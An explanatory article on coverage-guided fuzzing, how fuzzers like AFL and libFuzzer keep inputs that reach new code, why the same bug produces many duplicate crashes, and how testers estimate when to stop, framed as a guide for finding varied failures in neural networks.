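# Coverage-guided fuzzing and crash deduplication as a guide to finding varied failures in neural networks

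## What a fuzzer does and why it finds the same bug many times

Fuzzing is a method of testing software in which one program, the fuzzer, repeatedly runs another program, the target, on inputs that the target's developers may not have expected, and records the runs that go wrong. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, recount that one of them was logged on from home over a telephone line during a storm, and stray characters from the noisy line were crashing ordinary UNIX programs. They wrote a program called fuzz, which gave the method its name, to generate random characters, and fed up to 100,000 characters at a time to 88 utilities on several versions of UNIX. On each system, between 24% and 33% of the utilities they tried crashed or hung, including the text editors vi and emacs. The failure rate was 24.5% on the version that IBM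 had put through commercial product testing, hardly better than on the others.

They classified each run as a crash, a hang or a normal ending, and counted every normal ending as a success whatever the program had printed. Testers call the check that decides whether a run failed the oracle. The simplest oracle is still the one from 1989, in which the fuzzer records a failure when the operating system kills the target, typically for accessing memory it isn't allowed to access. This check takes almost no computation, but it misses many failures. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a memory error that overwrites one valid address with another. The program then runs to the end and returns a wrong result, which this oracle doesn't detect.

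Sanitizers catch such cases. They are compiler tools that build extra checks into the target, so that it stops and reports a memory error when the error happens. AddressSanitizer, for example, keeps a map of which memory addresses are valid and checks it before the program uses an address, which makes the target run 73% slower on average. Other sanitizers detect reads of uninitialised memory, integer overflow, or two threads using the same memory at once. Sanitizers don't check whether a program's answer is correct. To check that, testers often run two programs that should give the same answer and look for inputs on which they differ.

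Random characters were enough to break the utilities of 1989, but they rarely work on a target that expects structured input. Manès and colleagues give the example of a program that does something only if a 32-bit input equals 42, which a random guess matches about once in 4.3 billion tries. An MP3 player is even harder to test this way, since it rejects nearly every random file before any interesting code runs. Most fuzzers therefore start from seeds, which are usually valid inputs, and alter them slightly by flipping bits, deleting or inserting blocks of bytes, splicing in part of another seed, or putting in values that programmers often forget to handle, such as 0 and −1. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, also reads four bytes of the seed as an integer and adds or subtracts a number below 35. The altered file is still mostly valid, so the target accepts it and processes the altered part in deeper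 code. The set of seeds that a fuzzer keeps is called its corpus.

### Blind, coverage-guided and analytical fuzzers

Fuzzers differ most in how much they observe of each run. A black-box, or blind, fuzzer observes only the target's input and output. If an altered file gets through the parser and reaches code that no earlier file had reached, but doesn't cause a crash, a blind fuzzer treats it the same as a file that the target rejected at the first byte.

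A grey-box fuzzer also uses a trace of the code that each run passed through. To record it, the compiler (or an emulator, if there is no source code) adds small recorders to the target. The trace is usually edge coverage, a record of which jumps the run made between blocks of code. Coverage-guided fuzzers such as AFL and libFuzzer keep the inputs that reach new code and alter them to make more inputs. This is now the standard approach, and *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) reports that OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service, includes more than 1,000 open-source projects.

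White-box fuzzers analyse the target's logic, commonly through dynamic symbolic execution. This technique runs the program on a real input and records, as a formula, the conditions that the input met at each branch. To explore the other side of a branch, the fuzzer negates that branch's condition and uses a constraint solver to find an input that satisfies the new formula. The technique is slow because the tool has to follow and analyse every instruction.

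A blind fuzzer can pass the test for 42 only by luck. Plain edge coverage does not help much, since a guess of 43 takes the same branch as a guess of four billion. Some grey-box fuzzers split the comparison into four one-byte steps, each with its own branch, so that four guesses at odds of 1 in 256 replace a single guess at 1 in 4.3 billion. A white-box fuzzer reads the condition and solves it. In practice the categories overlap, and several tools alternate between fast coverage-guided runs and occasional symbolic analysis of the branches those runs fail to get past.

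### Crashes and bugs

A crash is one observed failure on one input. A bug is the underlying fault that a single fix would remove. The utility tsort, one of those that Miller and colleagues broke, shows how far apart the two can be. It contained this line:

`x = fscanf(input,"%s%s",precedes, follows);`

The line reads two words from the input, without limiting their length, and stores them in two arrays, `precedes` and `follows`, which have room for 50 characters each. C adds a character to mark the end of each word, so any word of 50 characters or more writes past the end of its array. A word slightly too long may do no visible harm, depending on what is next to the array in memory, but any sufficiently long word will crash the program. There are 94^60 different words of 60 printable characters. A fuzzer could report crashes from this line for as long as it ran, but they would all come from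 one bug, which a limit on the length of each word would fix.

These crashes can look different from one another. The surplus characters overwrite whatever the program had stored there, and the program fails when it next uses that data, perhaps much later and in an unrelated function. Miller and colleagues found a different kind of bug, a null pointer, in the prolog interpreter. The interpreter crashed at once on a Sun 4, but on a VAX it read whatever was at address zero and crashed only when it used that value.

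*FirmReBugger* (Duong, Chesser and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case from firmware, the software built into devices. A program named Heat Press reads a length from a peripheral and uses it without checking that the data will fit in the buffer. A length that is too large overwrites variables stored after the buffer, and since many parts of the program use those variables, one missing check causes crashes all over the code. The paper also gives an example of the reverse, in a program named Gateway. Two separate buffers sit close together, and an overrun of either one can corrupt the same function pointer, so the program can crash at the same spot for two different reasons.

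The place where a program crashes is not always a good clue to the bug. Bai, She and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SoK*, a survey of how Linux kernel bugs get from discovery to repair. They used 6,946 fixed bugs reported by syzbot, Google's kernel-fuzzing service. In 10.3% of cases the fix was outside the directory where the crash occurred, and in 4.2% it was in a different subsystem. For example, one crash in the code that reads mount options came from a conflict between security modules two subsystems away. These displaced bugs took a median of 55 days to fix, compared with 33 days for the rest.

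In the same data, at least 4.1% of the fixes repaired an earlier fix in the set. This slightly weakens the definition of a bug as "the fault that a single fix would remove", because a fix may itself be faulty. The definition is still useful because people can test it by applying the patch, rerunning the old crashing inputs and seeing which ones still fail.

### Why the same bug keeps coming back

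A fuzzer samples inputs, so it finds each bug in proportion to the share of inputs that trigger it. Suppose one input in a thousand triggers bug A and one in ten million triggers bug B. After a hundred million runs, the fuzzer would record about 100,000 crashes from A and about ten from B. The real ratio may be more uneven, because when an input could trigger both bugs, the program crashes at the first one it reaches and the other goes unrecorded.

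Working from seeds adds to the repetition. If a seed contains a long field, most of its altered copies contain one too. Some fuzzers also put crashing inputs back into the corpus as new seeds, a practice that BFF, a blind fuzzer, calls crash recycling. Until somebody fixes the bug or changes the fuzzer's settings, nothing in the basic loop marks a crash as already found. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) reports that, by default, libFuzzer stops at the first crash, while AFL keeps running and tries to collect different ones.

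This leaves anyone who runs a fuzzer with two jobs. One is to get the search to reach failures unlike those it has already found. The obvious way is to fix the known bug and start again, but judging by the Linux figures, the fix can take a month or more. In the meantime the known bug uses up runs, and it can also corrupt the record that guides the search. Firmware often has no memory protection, so an overrun can send the program into code it could not otherwise reach, and the fuzzer counts this as progress. When Duong and colleagues repaired the one known bug in a thermostat's firmware and fuzzed it again, they found that more than 35% of the original coverage had come from exploiting that bug. Searches also stall without such interference. *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual causes, which include inputs whose parts must agree with each other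 and faults that appear only when several conditions are met at once.

The other job is deduplication, which means grouping the crashes so that each group stands for one bug. A rule that groups crashes by where they occur would split the single Heat Press bug into many groups and merge the two Gateway bugs into one group. Splitting wastes the time of whoever reads the reports. Merging is arguably worse, because it can hide a bug that the fuzzer has found. Knowing for certain which crashes share a bug takes a person with the source code, and there are rarely enough people to do this. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models find bugs, scores models on distinct crash signatures, on the grounds that manual analysis of every finding is impractical. Each signature consists of a fault type and up to three function names.

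### The shortage of readers

Duong and colleagues report that finding the root cause of a firmware crash usually took them between 30 minutes and four hours. In the firmware of a radio-controlled door lock, one easily triggered bug had produced about 1,600 crashes. At 30 minutes each, one person would need 800 hours, or twenty working weeks, to examine them all and learn about a single bug. In practice, people examine some of the crashes and stop. When Duong and colleagues went through the crashes again, they found another bug that the original evaluation had missed, as had published evaluations of five other fuzzers on the same program. They attribute the misses to the number of crashes. This is a guess about other people's work, but it is believable because six evaluations missed the same bug.

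Language models that search code for faults have since brought the same problem to projects that had their fuzzing under control. In the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Daniel Stenberg (2026), who leads development of the data-transfer tool curl, says that each vulnerability report takes hours to days to assess, and that duplicates arrive because several people run the same tools. He also quotes Contrast Security's calculation that an AI scan of one large application cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings, which would have cost $128,000 to assess at half an hour of an engineer's time each. At QEMU, an open-source emulator, one account filed 120 plausible-looking issues within a few minutes, and *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026) describes the developers' debates over how much effort such reports deserve, given the risk of missing a genuine one. GitHub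 and Microsoft ran a pilot to reduce the findings before they reached maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that it turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked reports for six projects.

If people can read only 99 reports, those reports should cover as many different bugs as possible. That requires both a search that explores beyond a single overrun and grouping that keeps duplicate reports of that overrun from taking up 90 of the 99.

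### The question for neural networks

Neural networks also fail on many inputs, possibly for only a few reasons. An image classifier may mislabel thousands of photographs, or a language model may give thousands of false or harmful answers, and a few faults could account for most of them. As with program crashes, people can examine only a few of these failures. But a network doesn't leave the records that a program does. It carries out much the same arithmetic on every input, so runs don't differ in which branches they take. It also computes wrong answers the same way as right ones, with no stack trace (the list of functions active at the moment of a crash) to show where things went wrong. If a patch to a program makes two failures disappear together, that shows they had the same cause. Retraining a network doesn't provide the same evidence, because it can change a vast number of parameters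 at once. It is an open question which fuzzing methods depend on the records that programs leave, and whether anything inside a network can replace them.

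## Keeping the inputs that reach new code

AFL's author, Michal Zalewski, described the fuzzer's coverage-guided loop in *implementation porn for the morbidly curious* (2014), a post to the tool's mailing list. When work on AFL stopped, a community project continued it as AFL++. Its guide, *The afl-fuzz approach*, gives essentially the same loop:

1. The fuzzer loads the user's seeds into a queue.
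2. It takes the next seed and trims it, cutting out blocks of bytes as long as the target's recorded run stays the same.
3. It alters the seed, runs the target on the result, and records which edges the run took and how often.
4. It compares this record with everything that earlier runs did. If the run did something new without crashing, the altered input joins the queue as a seed. The fuzzer sets crashing inputs aside and discards the rest.
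5. After many alterations of one seed, often tens of thousands, it moves to the next. At the end of the queue it starts again from the beginning.

The loop has no natural end, and AFL++'s developers expect most jobs to run for days or weeks. They also advise aiming for more than 500 runs a second, or about 43 million a day. At that rate the comparison in step 4 has to be very fast, so AFL keeps a compact, slightly inaccurate record of each run.

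### How the fuzzer recognises a new run

AFL records a run in a table of 65,536 bytes, the bitmap, in which each byte counts how many times the run took a particular edge. AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz* describes the scheme, although the developers now label the document outdated. The compiler gives each block of code a random number. Each time a run enters a block, a few added instructions work out which byte to increase:

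`index = current block XOR (previous block shifted right by one bit)`

XOR compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Suppose block A has the number 1010 and block B has 0110 (the real numbers are longer). For a jump from A to B, shifting 1010 gives 0101, and 0110 XOR 0101 is 0011, so byte 3 goes up by one. For a jump from B to A, shifting 0110 gives 0011, and 1010 XOR 0011 is 1001, so byte 9 goes up instead. Without the shift, both jumps would add to byte 12 (1100), and every jump from a block to itself would add to byte 0. The code in Zalewski's 2014 post did not yet have the shift.

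The fuzzer can check a table of this size in microseconds, but two edges sometimes share a byte by chance. This affects about 7% of edges in a target with 10,000 branches and about 30% in one with 50,000. If a run takes a new edge whose byte already belongs to an old one, the fuzzer may discard the input. Each byte also counts only to 255 before returning to zero, so an edge that a run takes exactly 256 times looks like an edge it never took. Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues report in *AFL++* that making the counter skip zero improved both coverage and speed, while stopping it at 255 made AFL perform worse.

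The fuzzer sorts each edge's count into one of eight buckets: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. It keeps an input if the run takes an edge that no earlier run took, or if the count for a known edge falls into a new bucket for that edge. A second pass through code that normally runs once therefore counts as new, but running a loop 48 times instead of 47 does not.

The whitepaper illustrates the rule for edges with three runs, in this order:

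| Run | Path through the code | Edges not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → B → C → D → E | AB, BC, CD, DE |
| 2 | A → B → C → A → E | CA, AE |
| 3 | A → B → C → A → B → C → A → B → C → D → E | none |

The third run takes a very different path from the other two, but a fuzzer that ignores edge counts would not treat it as new, because every edge in it is already recorded. AFL normally groups the counts into buckets, and would then keep the run, because it takes AB and BC three times each and CA twice, while the earlier runs took each of these edges at most once.

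AFL ignores the order of the edges. Suppose that A is a program's main loop, B is a function that frees a piece of memory, and C is a function that reads it. The runs A → C → A → B → A and A → B → A → C → A take the same four edges once each, but only the second reads the memory after the program has freed it. AFL was deliberately designed this way because the number of possible orders grows very quickly with the length of a run, and a fuzzer that kept an input for each would have far more seeds than it could use. Under AFL's rule, the queue for most targets grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 inputs. AFL keeps 10–30% of them for new edges and the rest for new counts.

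### Why inputs that do not crash are worth keeping

*Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2017) uses a tiny program to show what the queue achieves. The program reads four characters and checks them one at a time, continuing only if the last check succeeded. It crashes if the characters spell "bad!".

A fuzzer that picks all four bytes at random has a one in 256^4 chance of getting them right on each try, so it needs about 4.3 billion tries on average. Suppose instead that the fuzzer keeps each partial success. About one try in 256 puts a "b" in first place. That input doesn't crash the program, but it reaches the second check, which no earlier input had reached, so the fuzzer keeps it as a seed. Starting from this seed, the fuzzer needs about 256 more tries to find the "a", then 256 for the "d" and 256 for the "!". The total is about 4 × 256, or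 1,024, tries.

This figure assumes that the program makes four separate checks, that the fuzzer changes only the byte that needs changing each time, and that it works only on its newest seed. If the program compared all four bytes at once, the fuzzer would have no partial success to keep. Böhme and colleagues drop the second assumption. Their fuzzer picks one of the four bytes at random, so each step succeeds once in 1,024 tries and the total rises to about 4,096. By the same reasoning, a file of 1,000 bytes would take about a million tries, which is about 4,000 times fewer than 4.3 billion. A fuzzer that changed one byte of its original seed at a time and kept nothing could reach "bad!" only if the seed already had three of the four characters right.

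Real programs show the same effect. The whitepaper reports a test on GNU patch, a program that applies lists of changes to files, starting from a dummy text file:

| What the fuzzer kept | Blocks reached | Edges reached |
|---|---|---|
| Starting file only, no fuzzing | 156 | 163 |
| Nothing (blind fuzzing) | 228 | 265 |
| Inputs that reached new blocks | 855 | 1,130 |
| Inputs that took new edges | 1,452 | 2,070 |
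| Inputs with new edges or new counts | 1,765 | 2,597 |

The blind fuzzer produced only the first four bytes of a valid list of changes, while the fuzzer using AFL's full rule built a list with four separate changes. These results come from one program and measure code reached, not bugs found. In a similar test limited to simple alterations such as bit flips, AFL's full rule led to one crash and the other methods to none, too few to conclude much from. According to the whitepaper, some earlier fuzzers kept a single best input and tried to improve it, but in AFL's tests this was hardly better than blind fuzzing. A large queue lets the fuzzer explore parts of a file format that can't occur together in one file.

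### Sharing the effort among seeds

With thousands of seeds in the queue, the fuzzer has to decide how many alterations each one gets. AFL first picks a set of favoured seeds. For each edge, it finds the seed that covers the edge with the best combination of short running time and small size, then chooses from these seeds a set that still covers every edge. This set is usually a fifth to a tenth the size of the queue. While new favoured seeds are waiting, AFL skips 99% of the others.

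This removes redundant seeds, but most of the inputs that AFL generates still follow the same few paths. A path is the whole set of edges and counts that a run records. When Böhme and colleagues ran AFL for ten minutes on nm, a tool that lists the symbols in program files, 30% of the paths had received only one input each, while 10% had received between 1,000 and 100,000. The busy paths are often the ones that reject invalid files. In a hypothetical example they give, the target rejects 90% of the files made by altering a valid image and 99.999% of those made by altering an invalid one. Once rejected files enter the queue as seeds, they use up a large share of the runs and rarely lead to new paths.

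AFL gives a seed roughly the same number of alterations each time its turn comes. If that number were 65,536 in the "bad!" example, the fuzzer would make 262,144 tries before the crash, because it would go on working on each old seed long after it had found the next one. AFLFast, the version of AFL that Böhme and colleagues built, starts with a small number and raises it:

`alterations = min( (α / β) × 2^s / f, M )`

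Here α is AFL's own score for the seed, β is a constant that keeps the first turn short, s is how many times the fuzzer has already chosen the seed, f is how many inputs so far have followed the same path, and M is an upper limit. The number doubles with each turn, but a large f lowers it, so it grows most for seeds on paths that few inputs have followed. AFLFast also takes these seeds earlier in each pass through the queue.

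In eight 24-hour runs on nm, AFLFast found six previously unreported vulnerabilities about seven times faster than AFL, and three more that AFL did not find. A separate team tested both fuzzers on the 150 programs of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automated hacking systems, and found that AFLFast exposed errors 19 times faster on average. In one run of that comparison, though, AFL found four errors that AFLFast missed, while AFLFast found seven that AFL missed.

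AFL++ includes AFLFast's formulas and an experimental setting that favours seeds with rarely taken edges. Its page on power schedules says AFLFast seems to do poorly when several fuzzers share a queue, because a fuzzer that imports a seed has no accurate count of how often the others have followed that seed's path.

libFuzzer, the other fuzzer that OSS-Fuzz has long relied on, records features. A feature is a branch together with how often the run took it. libFuzzer used to give more effort to the seeds it had found most recently. In *Boosting Fuzzer Efficiency* (Böhme, Manès and Cha, 2023), the developers of an extension named Entropic replaced this rule with one based on Shannon's entropy, a measure of how much an observer learns on average from one more sample:

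`H = −(p1 ln p1 + p2 ln p2 + ...)`

Each p is the share of a seed's altered copies that show a given feature. If three quarters of the copies show one feature and a quarter show another, H is 0.56. An even split between two features gives 0.69. If half show one feature, a quarter show a second and a quarter show a third, H is 1.04. A real run shows many features at once, so Entropic rescales the shares to add up to one. Entropic chooses seeds with a high H more often because their copies behave in more varied ways.

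Entropic corrects two problems with the basic formula. First, a seed that the fuzzer has never altered scores zero, so the fuzzer would never choose it. Entropic instead starts by assuming that all features are equally likely and updates this assumption as results come in. Second, different seeds get almost identical scores, because a few features appear in nearly every run and dominate the sum. Entropic therefore counts only features that are rare across the whole search.

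Entropic's developers compared it with the old rule on 263 open-source programs for six hours each. Entropic covered more features in 77% of the programs, and in about half of them it needed less than half the time to match the old rule's coverage. It also found three bugs that the old rule missed. The developers had removed the projects' own seeds because, with those seeds, discovery often stopped soon after the start. The gain may therefore be smaller for a project whose corpus is already good. Google tested Entropic independently and made it libFuzzer's default. According to LLVM's documentation, libFuzzer's original developers have moved to a newer fuzzer, Centipede, and libFuzzer now receives only bug fixes.

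### What happens to crashing inputs

AFL's loop checks for a crash before it checks for new coverage, so an input that crashes the target goes into a separate set and never becomes a seed, however much new code it reached. AFL++ saves the input if the run included a jump that no earlier crash had, and names the file after the seed it came from so that a developer can compare the two. BFF does the opposite with crash recycling, which reuses crashing inputs as seeds. AFL has a similar, separate mode for studying a known crash, which starts from a crashing input and discards every alteration that doesn't crash.

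Setting crashes aside does not stop the fuzzer from finding them again. The seed that led to the crash is still in the queue, and the same small alteration will trigger the bug again. A preference for rare paths can make this worse. If few inputs follow that seed's path, AFLFast alters it more often, and many of the altered inputs may trigger the same bug. These methods steer the search by how often it has visited a piece of code and ignore which bugs it has already found there.

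The separation also works only if the bug causes a crash. An input that corrupts memory without stopping the program looks like a successful run, and it becomes a seed if it reaches new code. This is how a single bug came to account for so much of the apparent coverage in the thermostat firmware that Duong and colleagues studied. They note that the developers of two other firmware fuzzers, MultiFuzz and Hoedur, had encountered the same problem.

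### Whether more coverage means more bugs

A fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs, but the fuzzer with the highest coverage doesn't necessarily find the most bugs. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) tested whether it does. They ran each of ten fuzzers 20 times on each of 24 C programs, for 23 hours per run, which took about 13 years of processor time. The runs produced 341,595 bug reports. Automatic grouping reduced these to 409, which two engineers sorted by hand into 235 distinct bugs. No fuzzer found any bugs in seven of the programs.

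In the other 17 programs, the number of branches covered and the number of bugs found rose together, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean that the two always rose in step. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correlation compares the two totals at successive moments of a run. Neither total can fall, so they were bound to rise together to some extent.

Coverage and bug counts agree only moderately on which fuzzer is better. When Böhme and colleagues ranked the ten fuzzers on each program by coverage and by bugs found, the correlation between the rankings was 0.38 after one hour and 0.50 after 23 hours. They also compared fuzzers in pairs. When a pair differed significantly on both measures, the fuzzer with more coverage found fewer bugs in about 11% of programs. When only the difference in coverage had to be significant, the measures disagreed in about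 23% of programs. The 23% figure is more relevant to a tester whose fuzzers have found no bugs yet, because that tester has only coverage to go by.

Two separate rounds of ranking by coverage gave nearly the same order, so chance is not the main reason for the disagreement. But bug counts are an imperfect standard too. Ranking the fuzzers by number of bugs and by time to the first bug gave a correlation of 0.67, so 0.50 is weaker evidence against coverage than it would be if those two rankings agreed perfectly.

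An input can run faulty code without triggering the bug, because the bug may also need particular data or a particular sequence of steps. In tsort, every input with two words runs the faulty line, but only a long word, such as one of sixty characters, overflows the array. Within 15 minutes, the fuzzers in the 2022 experiments had covered most of the branches they would ever reach, but they kept finding bugs for hours afterwards.

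*From Coverage to Causes* (2025) makes a similar criticism about fuzzing JavaScript engines, the programs that run the code in web pages. A fuzzer may cover every edge of an engine over many runs without ever taking the combination of edges that triggers a bug. Once a harmless script has covered a piece of code, the fuzzer does not keep a later script that only runs the same code with more dangerous data.

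Evidence from everyday use is more favourable to coverage, but harder to interpret. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, examined about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects in OSS-Fuzz and found that bugs were more likely to turn up when coverage had changed, up or down. Developers change the projects' code between sessions, and new code can raise or lower coverage and introduce bugs. Some of the link is therefore probably due to those changes and not to the fuzzer searching more deeply.

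Böhme and colleagues still consider coverage an excellent goal for the search, because bugs are too rare to guide it. To compare fuzzers, they recommend reporting both coverage and bugs found on at least ten programs, with at least ten runs of 12 hours or more on each program.

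## Recognising a plateau and changing the search

A fuzzer makes most of its discoveries early. Later it reaches plateaus, periods when it finds little or nothing new. The person running it then has to decide whether to wait, add machines, change the search or stop. Adding machines takes the least thought, but the extra runs mostly repeat old discoveries.

### The price of the next bug

*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) estimates how much a fuzzer gains from more computing power. It uses logs from almost 300 open-source programs, which AFL and libFuzzer had fuzzed for more than four years of processor time in total. With twice as many machines, the fuzzers would find the same bugs in half the time. But each additional bug found in the same time would require a multiple of the machines needed for the previous one.

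They illustrate this with a hypothetical case in which Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs, so Google runs 2.5 million for a month, finds five more bugs and fixes them. An attacker who then ran 250 million for a month would find at most five more.

Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by taking the log of an ordinary run and dividing every time stamp by the number of machines. With 512 machines, a crash after six hours became a crash after 42 seconds. The method therefore assumes, rather than shows, that twice the machines take half the time. The finding that new bugs take more and more machine time to find comes from the logs, in which discoveries slowed down over time. Each doubling of the running time added roughly the same number of new discoveries. Discoveries slowed even more on some programs. On Wireshark, a network analyser, AFL covered no more code with 64 simulated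 machines than with eight.

The simulation also assumes that all machines share every new seed immediately. Böhme and Falk ran 32 real fuzzers in parallel without a shared queue and found that coverage-guided fuzzers gained little more from the extra machines than blind fuzzers did.

The cost rises because some bugs are much easier to trigger than others. Suppose one input in 10 triggers a program's easiest bug, one in 100 triggers the next, one in 1,000 the next, and so on. A bug that an input triggers with probability p stays hidden through n inputs with probability (1 − p)^n. The expected number of bugs found is therefore:

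`found(n) = [1 − (1 − p1)^n] + [1 − (1 − p2)^n] + ...`

The table gives the chance that a blind fuzzer has found each of the first five bugs, and the expected total including rarer ones.

| Inputs run | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 3.7 |
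| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 4.7 |

If each bug is a tenth as likely as the one before, the fuzzer needs ten times as many inputs to find one more, however many it has already run. If each is half as likely, it needs twice as many. This rule fails if all bugs are equally likely. If there are ten bugs and each input has a one in 1,000 chance of triggering each of them, a thousand inputs would find about six and ten thousand would find all ten. Böhme and Falk infer that the chances are very unequal because simulations with unequal chances produce curves like the real ones. They didn't measure the chances of individual bugs.

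The number of duplicates also grows. Increasing the number of inputs from 100,000 to a million adds one new bug and about 90,000 more crashes from the bug that is easiest to trigger.

All of this holds for a fuzzer that doesn't change. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners about the result, several recommended building a better fuzzer. One of them, Cornelius Aschermann, pointed out that better alterations and feedback can reduce the effort needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude. Keeping partial successes had this effect for the program that crashes on "bad!".

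### Estimating what is left

Before changing the search, a tester wants to know how much more the current one is likely to find, but people often guess. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, recalls a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, so individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

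The time since AFL last found a new path, which AFL displays, can be a badly misleading guide to whether a search is slowing down. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) gives the example of a run on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, the latest 18 minutes earlier. After 24 hours, it had found only about 150 more, the latest 31 seconds earlier. The shorter time suggested that the search was speeding up, although it had almost stopped finding new paths.

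A steadier estimate comes from a formula that Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good devised, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts, while working on the German navy's Enigma ciphers. Ecologists use it too. An ecologist who has caught thousands of insects in a rainforest may want to know how likely the next one is to belong to a species that nobody has caught yet. For a fuzzer, each input is an insect, and its species is whatever the tester wants to count, such as the path it takes. The discovery probability is the chance that the next input shows a new species, and the Good–Turing estimate of it is:

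`discovery probability ≈ species seen exactly once / inputs run`

This works because an input would have been new to the rest of the run only if no other input showed its species, which means the fuzzer saw that species exactly once. The share of such inputs in the run is therefore a reasonable guess at the chance that the next input will be new.

In the libjpeg-turbo run, AFL had followed 447 paths exactly once after 63.6 million inputs. The estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was therefore 447 / 63,600,000, or about seven in a million. That is one new path every 142,000 inputs, or every minute and a half. A day into the run, AFL had followed 95 paths exactly once after 124.8 million inputs, and the estimate had fallen to about one in 1.3 million, or one new path every 15 minutes.

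A related formula estimates the total number of species from those seen once and those seen twice:

`total ≈ species found + (seen once)² / (2 × seen twice)`

After 12 hours, AFL had followed 70 paths exactly twice, so the estimated total was 4,944 + 447² / 140, or about 6,370 paths. After 24 hours there were 42 such paths, and the same calculation gives about 5,200. AFL had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week, so the later estimate was too low, even though it came from twice as much data.

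AFL found no crashes in libjpeg-turbo all week. The Good–Turing estimate can still put an upper limit on the chance of a crash if the tester counts a crash as a species of its own. Any crash would then be a new species, so the next input is no more likely to crash than to show something new. After one day, the estimate put the risk of a crash at no more than about one in 1.3 million per input.

This assurance is weaker than it may sound, since AFL was running 1.3 million inputs every 15 minutes. It also covers only failures the oracle can detect and inputs this fuzzer would make from these seeds, so it doesn't extend to files an attacker writes by hand.

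### Why a fuzzer that learns is hard to predict

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the chance of finding each species stays the same throughout the run. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption whenever it adds a seed. In the "bad!" example, the fuzzer can't reach the crash from its first seed, but once it has kept "bad?", each try from that seed has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it. An estimate that averages over the whole run gives too much weight to the early period, when the crash was out of reach.

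*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for blind fuzzing substantially underestimate the residual risk for coverage-guided fuzzers. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to bring the real risk down to that level.

The estimate can also be too high if the tester counts branches or blocks as species, because one input usually runs many pieces of code and can add many new species at once. Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*. After 99 runs, the fuzzer has seen four blocks exactly once. The hundredth run enters a long, rarely used section of the program, and the number of blocks seen exactly once jumps to 1,021. The Good–Turing estimate becomes 1,021 / 100, or about 10, which is impossible for a probability.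 Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one block seen in no other run. There are three, so the estimate is 3 / 100.

In tests on eight real programs, this correction's median error was a fifth of the usual estimate's when coverage guidance was switched off. A tester who used it to decide when to stop would have wasted about a seventh as much time as with the usual estimate. With guidance switched on, the corrected estimate was about 33 times too high on average, and an older method designed for coverage-guided fuzzers was about 2,600 times too low. A tester who relied on the older method would be much too confident that no bugs were left.

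Estimates of how much code is reachable have also tended to be too low. Some researchers have suggested that they become reliable once the fuzzer has seen as many species exactly once as exactly twice, because coverage guidance should have little effect by then. After a day on libjpeg-turbo, the fuzzer had seen 95 species once and 42 twice, so the run had not reached that point. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) published a plan to test the idea, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, before they collected results. They will compare estimates with guidance on and off, and run fuzzers on generated programs whose amount of reachable code is known.

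Even an accurate estimate of the present discovery rate may not hold for long. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo run, AFL had covered 70.5% of the statements, and extrapolation predicted 71.7% five minutes later. The actual figure was 83.3%. When Böhme and Falk ran AFL on libxml2, an XML library, for 90 days, coverage growth also suddenly accelerated partway through. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* explains more generally that if a program has one group of common bugs and another of very rare ones, the early results will look the same as if the rare group didn't exist.

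Testers can still use simple rules for stopping. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues give the example of stopping when the fuzzer covers fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes. Microsoft's post suggests fuzzing until finding and handling the next bug would cost more than leaving it in the product, allowing for the chance that someone else finds it. Testers can use these rules to recognise when a search has become unproductive, but the remedy depends on the cause.

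### When the search cannot reach new code

A coverage report lists the code that no run has reached. Some of it may be unreachable with any input. For the rest, the tester can look for the last branch that the runs reach but don't get past, then try to work out what an input would need to pass it.

One common obstacle is a fixed sequence of bytes. Hazimeh's doctoral thesis on fuzzing, *To Infinity, and Beyond (Coverage)* (2024), gives the example of PNG images, which must start with the same eight bytes. Random bytes match them once in 2^64 tries on average, which would take over a billion years at 43 million runs a day.

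Adding a valid PNG file as a seed removes the obstacle immediately. New seeds are often the easiest remedy, and they work best when they use features that the old seeds lack. A thousand more holiday photographs will probably run the same code in an image library as the first ten did, but a single image with an unusual colour format may reach new code.

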